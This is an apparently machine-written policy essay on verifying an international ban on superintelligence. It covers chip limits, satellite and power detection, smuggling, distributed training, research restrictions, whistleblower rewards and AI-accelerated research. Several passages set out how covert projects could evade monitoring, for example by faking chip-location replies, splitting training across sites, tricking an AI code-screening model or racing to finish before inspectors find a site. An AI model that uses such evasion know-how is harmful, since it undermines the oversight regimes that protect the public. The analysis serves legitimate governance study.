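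The table uses the slower assumption. It also gives the time needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which leading laboratories had passed by 2025, and the power each site would need. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The last column is based on Scher and colleagues' views of how easily governments could find each size of site.

| H100s | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
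|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | About 500 years | Low |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Probably good |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Very good |

The most worrying case in the table is a site with 1,000 chips. It could cross the Strict Threshold in a month, and governments might not find it. But it would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and models trained at that scale have not been superintelligent.

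As the last row shows, declared chips can be dangerous too. A country with 100,000 chips in a declared data centre could expel the inspectors and exceed the Strict Threshold the same day. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its chips first, but a government that wanted to race ahead could ignore both rules. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use.

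### How better algorithms weaken the limit

The times in the table would shrink as algorithms improved, by a factor of three each year according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. They point out that one invention, the transformer design behind today's chatbots, brought roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

One higher estimate is about six times a year, and Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, has since suggested 16 to 60 times. The lowest estimate is based on how well language models predict text, while Scher's is based on how much less computing power later developers needed to match an earlier model's test scores. Those developers may also have had better data or trained their models on the answers of stronger ones. A ban would remove some of that help by stopping anyone from training stronger models.

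At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 chips perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. They would therefore need algorithms 500 times as efficient to match, in one year of training, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The wait for those algorithms is:

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

The technical body could respond by lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight, as Scher and colleagues suggest it might have to. Halving the limit would add ln(2) ÷ ln(yearly gain) years. The first row of the table is an invented case in which restrictions on research slow progress to a yearly gain of 1.5 times.

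| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 16 chips could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model | Time bought by halving the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 | 20 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 | 8 months |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 5 months |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 3 months |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 2 months |

At the highest estimate, the limit would lose most of its value before governments found all the small groups of chips. Lowering it further would hardly help, and regulators would soon have to monitor gaming computers. Chip tracking could support a ban lasting decades only if governments also slowed the research.

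The table may exaggerate what small groups could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. A project with 16 chips might therefore gain much less each year than a laboratory with 100,000.

### What RAND's researchers think is possible

Baker and colleagues studied how governments could check many kinds of AI rule, including a halt to development. Their paper has not been through formal peer review, and Scher and Thiergart of MIRI were among those who commented on it. They are optimistic in the long run. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, each of which could in principle work alone:

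- security features inside the chips, which would record what the chips had done;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use;
- three methods that rely on people or intelligence services, including interviews with staff.

Using several detection methods makes cheating much riskier. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. But the methods have to cover every way of cheating, because a careful cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors were least likely to notice. For example, perfect checks at declared data centres would not reveal a secret one.

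The technical methods are not ready. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the security features in current AI chips. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Adding sensors to existing chips would be cheaper, but governments might need millions of sensors, and engineers still have to solve several problems in interpreting the readings.

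Sensors would also leave a margin of error. Suppose inspectors could account for 98% of the work done by 100,000 chips. The other 2% would equal the work of 2,000 chips, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in about two weeks. To rule out the hidden use of 16 chips' worth of power, inspectors would need to account for more than 99.98% of the work. No one expects such precision, so they would have to rely more on slow connections and software checks.

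Slow connections alone would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to the rest of the data centre. This group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about seven and a half months, so inspectors would still have to check what it was doing.

The RAND and MIRI researchers differ most over how small a project governments need to find. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggest that starting at hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. They warn that smaller limits would intrude more on people's computers and require more precise methods. Their work therefore supports the claim that governments could eventually police frontier laboratories, but not that they could enforce a 16-chip limit.

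Baker and colleagues also think that, as chips and algorithms improve, monitoring probably cannot keep any given level of AI ability out of reach for ever. They see it as a way to give society time to understand the newest models and use them for defence before those models spread. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production and expensive experiments, as the MIRI draft would, but Baker and colleagues call this costly. If they are right, a ban could not be permanent and would need a plan for using the time it provided.

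### Smuggled and untracked chips

American export controls are the best test so far of whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many chips have reached China anyway. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into the country, but they cite no source. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

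The width of that range matters as much as the middle figure. Two years after the controls began, careful researchers could not say whether the number was nearer ten thousand or several hundred thousand. A secret project with only 1% of the chips in the middle estimate would have 1,400 and could reach the Strict Threshold in about three weeks.

A single smuggling ring can deal in enough chips to reach the Strict Threshold. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. The authorities stopped some of the chips before they left the country. At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, which could reach the threshold in under a week.

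American export controls are harder to enforce than a working agreement would be. The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce them, and most of the buyers probably want the chips for ordinary business. Under the MIRI draft, China's own police would search for undeclared chips, and Chinese companies would risk prosecution for hiding them. Smuggling to countries outside the agreement would remain a problem, though smugglers would have fewer large markets to sell to. The smuggling record is most relevant to the case supporters fear most, in which a government signs the agreement and then protects people who break it.

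Many legally bought chips are also hard to trace. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. If governments found 99% of two million chips, a developer who had the remaining 20,000 could reach the Strict Threshold in about a day and a half. To leave fewer than 1,000 missing, governments would have to find more than 99.95%.

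In practice the missing chips would belong to many owners, most of whom would have no interest in superintelligence. Sales records would also help, because most chips are in a few large data centres. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless someone could replace it. Counting would therefore probably become more reliable after the first few years, provided new chips did not leak from the factories.

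Inspectors could locate chips by measuring how quickly they respond to messages. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world send a chip a message and time its reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the message being sent must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. But owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software, and the chips' security is probably too weak to stop a determined state from faking the replies.

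### What satellites and electricity use reveal

The largest data centres are easy to find. A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines, substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Civilians can do much of this work too. Epoch AI uses commercial satellite images and public permits to estimate the size of the biggest American data centres, partly by counting their cooling units.

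A satellite image cannot show what a building's chips are doing, and it reveals less about smaller sites. By the estimate in the table, 10,000 chips would use 14 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably still find a site of that size. They propose sending inspectors to places with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them. A thousand chips would need only 1.4 megawatts, less than many large hospitals use.

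Satellites can therefore find sites down to about 10,000 chips, while the draft sets its limit at 16, more than 600 times lower. To find sites between those sizes, inspectors would have to use sales records, electricity bills and information from people who knew about them. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and searches for suspicious buildings useful additions but not reliable, because a careful enough state could defeat them. They add that hiding a site costs more and usually involves more people, any of whom might talk.

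A country with few data centres would be easier to monitor in this way than China or the United States, where one more site among hundreds would attract little attention. Consolidation would help by giving inspectors fewer sites to watch.

### Training across many sites

Splitting a training run between distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. Researchers have since found ways to reduce this, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. They conclude that governments might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Today's laboratories can build wherever power is cheap, but a country breaking an agreement would have more reason to spread out its chips.

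The draft deals with this partly by defining chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so dividing them between buildings would not make them legal. It would also forbid research on training methods that work outside monitored sites. But the definition does not help inspectors find the chips. Baker and colleagues think that following each chip from the factory would still work when searches for large buildings no longer did, as long as training still needed specialised AI chips. If training could run on thousands of ordinary computers, their technical methods would fail and governments would have to rely on the people involved.

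### How long a project could stay hidden

The Iraqi and Soviet weapons programmes suggest that a capable state might hide a project for years, although neither faced inspections as thorough as those in the MIRI draft. A project does not have to stay hidden for ever, only until it succeeds. If inspectors have the same chance of finding it each year, then:

chance of staying hidden = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^years

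Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 20% chance each year of finding a site with 1,000 chips and a 50% chance of finding one with 10,000. With today's methods, the smaller site would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and would have about a 17% chance of going undetected for that long. The larger site would need only nine and a half months and would have about a 58% chance of finishing undetected. A government that cheated might therefore prefer to build a larger site and finish quickly, even though inspectors would probably find a site of that size if they had more time.

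Inspectors would therefore need to find a large site within weeks or months. The draft's schedule of quick reports and 24-hour access seems designed for this, but the veto over inspections could use up the time this saves. Supporters can fairly reply that one training run is unlikely to produce superintelligence. A secret team would probably need many experiments and failed attempts, which would give inspectors more time. Better algorithms, however, would shorten the training and leave inspectors less time. If efficiency tripled each year, a site with 1,000 chips that waited two years before starting would need less than a year of training instead of eight.

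## Restricting and monitoring the research itself

AI improves through computing power, data and algorithms. Chip limits control only the first, so the MIRI draft would also restrict some research. The objection that a ban would drive research underground is strongest here, because researchers can hide an idea far more easily than a data centre.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend such a law in *Why a research ban?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They do not deny that it "seems extreme", and they call the need for a ban very bad news. But they point out that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, made it practical to train language models on specialised chips. More breakthroughs like that might let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers. Governments would then need much harsher measures, which would also fail sooner.

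In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check whether people were obeying limits on AI research. He leaves open exactly what to forbid. The most likely candidates are research that advances general-purpose AI, methods that would help people evade inspectors, such as training one model across many scattered sites, and perhaps work on better AI chips.

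### How little computing power a new idea needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize) catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit on operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

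The transformer itself needed very little. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single H100 could repeat all their experiments in about a day:

4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁵ seconds ≈ 28 hours

That is well under the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, so someone could make such a discovery without breaking its chip rules. Scher thinks a project this small would be effectively undetectable even if it were illegal, because he knows of no way to reliably find every group of eight chips in the world.

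Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed the failed ones. But failures would mainly slow a secret project down. If failed experiments used nine times as much computation as the published ones, an idea that appeared to need 10²¹ FLOP would really need 10²². Eight H100s would then take 36 days instead of about four.

The harder problem for a small group is knowing which of its ideas matter. Many ideas that do well in small experiments do little for large models, as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google have said. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest this. A researcher with eight chips might therefore collect dozens of promising methods without being able to tell which would improve a frontier model. Testing them properly would take more chips, and a larger collection of chips would be easier for governments to find.

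Some ideas need many chips from the start. ZeRO, a way to divide a model's memory among processors, took almost no training to develop, but its inventors used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Developing new ideas also seems to require increasing amounts of computing power. Barnett found that the hardware used to develop them roughly doubled in speed each year, and that the number of operations grew about 2.5 times a year. If these trends continue, developing a typical innovation in 2028 will involve about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers may be using more chips simply because they have more. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments, stop the bad ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small models.

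Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that progress in algorithms depends on training ever larger models, and so might slow greatly once nobody could train them. If that is right, chip limits would hold back research as well as training, and a ban would need fewer restrictions on scientists.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind:

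- governments running covert projects, which are good at security and may have data centres that inspectors know nothing about;
- established AI companies, which are very capable but generally obey the law;
- rogue academics and others with little money, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

He proposes 28 ways to expose or hinder them, in four groups.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
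|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Inspectors may not know where to look |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, approval of research plans | Misses anyone who has not declared their work |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code, scanning what people ask AI models to do | Misses chips that inspectors have not found |
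| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, guarding models that can do AI research | Does not reveal violations |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last group, prevent or discourage violations rather than detect them.

Scher's list of ways to detect covert projects begins with whistleblowers. He would give them a secure and anonymous way to report, protection from retaliation, payment, and perhaps asylum for themselves and their families. He models the payments on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government running a secret AI project would probably never pay a fine, so other countries would have to fund the rewards.

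The rewards could still be good value. Suppose a project employs 300 people, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that they all stay silent is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If each person involved has only a one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the project, the chance that it stays secret is 97%. Biopreparat's long secrecy suggests that the lower figure is more realistic. Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers would have to change people's behaviour a great deal to make exposure likely.

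Resident auditors would monitor organisations that had declared themselves. Scher would place them inside selected AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because forbidden research can look like ordinary programming and a large laboratory writes more code than anyone could read. Scher would therefore have an AI model screen all of the company's code and report only possible violations to the auditors, which would protect trade secrets. The auditors would need to make sure that the company submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the model.

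Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials about their work since the restrictions began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that the researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their own government of cheating with one of its officials in the room.

Scher would add lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Even a fairly good test would flag many innocent people. Suppose that 300 out of 30,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and that a test catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag 240 violators and 2,970 innocent researchers, so only about one in 13 of those flagged would be guilty. Inspectors could investigate the people flagged, but punishing them on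 the basis of the test would be indefensible.

Another of Scher's mechanisms would make secret discoveries less useful. Inspectors would review the code for training runs at monitored data centres, looking for methods that were not already known. A covert group could test an idea on a few hidden chips, but could not use it in a large run at a monitored site without exposing itself. If the best ideas need scale, this would deprive small groups of much of the benefit, but it would not stop a government from using such ideas in its own large secret data centre.

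Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easily countries could verify restrictions on research.

### Would research fall to 1–10% of its former level?

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the law. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. In *Why a research ban?* they say that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the few who remain. They give no source for the 99.9% figure.

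Estimates of how many people could do this research range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. If there are 30,000, his range implies that 300 to 3,000 would carry on, while the figure from Yudkowsky and Soares implies 30.

Scher's guess is most plausible for companies, because few investors would knowingly fund a crime. The limits imposed in 2001 cut American stem-cell research by more than a third even though it stayed legal, and the threat of prison would presumably have a larger effect.

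Compliance is less plausible for governments, which might cheat as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. If one state recruited 5,000 of the 30,000 researchers, about 17% would still be at work, well above Scher's range, even if everyone else obeyed. Researchers might also relabel forbidden work as something legal, especially if the law defined it vaguely.

Once a ban was in force, inspectors could test Scher's guess by finding out what the researchers were doing. This would be better than counting published papers, which would fall even if research continued in secret. If inspectors picked 1,000 researchers at random and confirmed that 950 had moved to permitted work, the result would be consistent with Scher's range. If they could not account for 300, the guess would probably be wrong. A sudden, unexplained improvement in some country's AI models would also count against it.

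Even a fall to 1% would only slow progress. Cotra uses a simple model in which progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on the computing power they have for experiments:

speed of progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour and computing power both fall to 10%, the rate of progress falls to 10%. If labour falls to 10% but the remaining researchers keep all the chips, as they might in a state project, the rate falls only to √0.1, or about 32%. The table applies these rates to the 500-fold efficiency gain that would let 16 chips train the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a year. It uses the estimate that efficiency now triples annually.

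| Effort that remains | Years needed if labour and computing power both fall | Years needed if only labour falls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 11 | 8 |
| 10% | 57 | 18 |
| 1% | 570 | 57 |

If Scher is right about the effort and chip limits also hold, a research ban could keep small groups from catching up for decades. Under the highest estimate of current progress, a 60-fold gain per year, the two periods in the 10% row shrink to about 15 and five years. Secret groups might progress more slowly than the model implies, because they could not easily read each other's results.

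### When AI does the research

These figures rest on the assumption that people do the research, but AI is doing a growing share of it. The best outside evidence of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

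Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the test results are analyzed, and that the figure is 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

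METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives more direct evidence that better models speed up research. METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Making training more efficient is the sort of work a research ban would target.

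AI still leaves much research work to people. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures on real work that AI is far less capable than the usual tests suggest.

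For a covert project, though, AI that only assists could be enough. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may be getting ten times as much done with AI's help. Training compute kept growing at its usual rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. In her model, the labour needed grows with the square of that speed-up, which makes it four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of up to 12 times in informal polls, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

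If Cotra is right and a secret team had equally good AI, the 1–10% of researchers who carried on could do 10–100% of the former work. A shortage of computing power would still slow them down. Suppose a covert project has 1% of the researchers and 0.1% of the computing power for experiments. Without AI, it would progress at √(0.01 × 0.001), or about 0.3%, of the former speed. Making its researchers ten times as productive would raise that to 1%.

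The AI would need chips too. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost $2,400 a day in October, TechRadar reports. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, that would pay for 40 H100s around the clock. Even if only a quarter of the cost reflects hardware, that is ten chips per researcher. At that rate, a secret team of 100 would need about 1,000 H100s, far above the MIRI draft's limit.

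The larger change would come if AI could do the research alone. Scher points out that a covert project, which now needs both experts and chips, would then need only chips. Governments could no longer find a project by watching a few tens of thousands of people, and hardly anyone would be left to blow the whistle. But monitoring AI models raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. Inspectors could scan what people asked the models to do, or allow chips to run only approved models.

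Scher would also try to prevent such AI from being built. He suggests, for example, limiting programming code to 5% of a new model's training data and requiring the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. That would probably make new models worse at writing software, one of the main business uses of AI. It might also come too late, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Scher doubts that companies' security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

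### What open science would lose

One of Scher's proposals would require researchers in sensitive fields to submit their results to inspectors before publishing them. The United States already has similar restrictions, as information about nuclear weapons design is secret by default and the government can block publication of some patent applications on security grounds. Computer scientists often share their code while a project is still under way, and those in restricted fields would have to stop doing so.

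Reviewers would struggle to tell which results were dangerous. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so an official who read their paper in 2017 might have seen only a better way to translate text. Reviewers strict enough to block that paper would also have blocked a great deal of harmless work. Many innovations in Barnett's catalogue are similarly general. FlashAttention, for instance, performs the same calculation as earlier methods more efficiently, which helps protein models as well as chatbots.

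The leading companies already keep much of their research secret, so this restriction would probably affect universities and open-source developers most. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Official secrecy would make work across the whole field harder to check, and the public would have to trust inspectors much as it now has to trust METR.

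Safety research could also suffer. METR's pilot study was meant to measure a danger, but its participants were improving a training program, which a broad ban might forbid. Some safety methods also make AI more capable. Researchers worked on training models with human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and the technique later helped turn language models into popular products. Blocking such work could make a ban last longer than its supporters intended, because FLI's statement calls for keeping the prohibition at least until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. Drafters could exempt safety research, but some people would use the exemption to disguise banned work.

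### Surveillance and free speech

Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where phones are not allowed, and intelligence agencies reading researchers' communications. He warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger would grow with the number of people monitored. Many employees with security clearances already accept monitoring comparable to what the staff of a few AI companies would face, but extending it to every software engineer would affect tens of millions of people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI.

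A ban on publishing algorithms, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour, would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. In March 1979 a federal judge did block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the article's author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information.

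Twenty years later, an appeals court ruled that the source code for an encryption program by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein was protected speech, and that export rules requiring a licence to publish it online were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Neither dispute settled whether Congress could outlaw the publication of a dangerous algorithm. A law against running certain experiments would be easier to defend because it would regulate conduct rather than speech, but it would not stop anyone from sharing ideas.

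Yudkowsky and Soares admit in *Why a research ban?* that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms, and that some might form an underground network to share them. They want governments to pursue such networks as seriously as they would pursue people enriching uranium in a garage. The comparison understates the difficulty of enforcement, because eight chips in an office would attract no attention.

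Their better argument is that restricting tens of thousands of specialists now might avoid more intrusive measures later. Without limits on research, governments that still wanted to prevent superintelligence might eventually have to monitor almost everyone's computers. But if the restrictions only slowed the research, people might end up living with both the restrictions and the monitoring.
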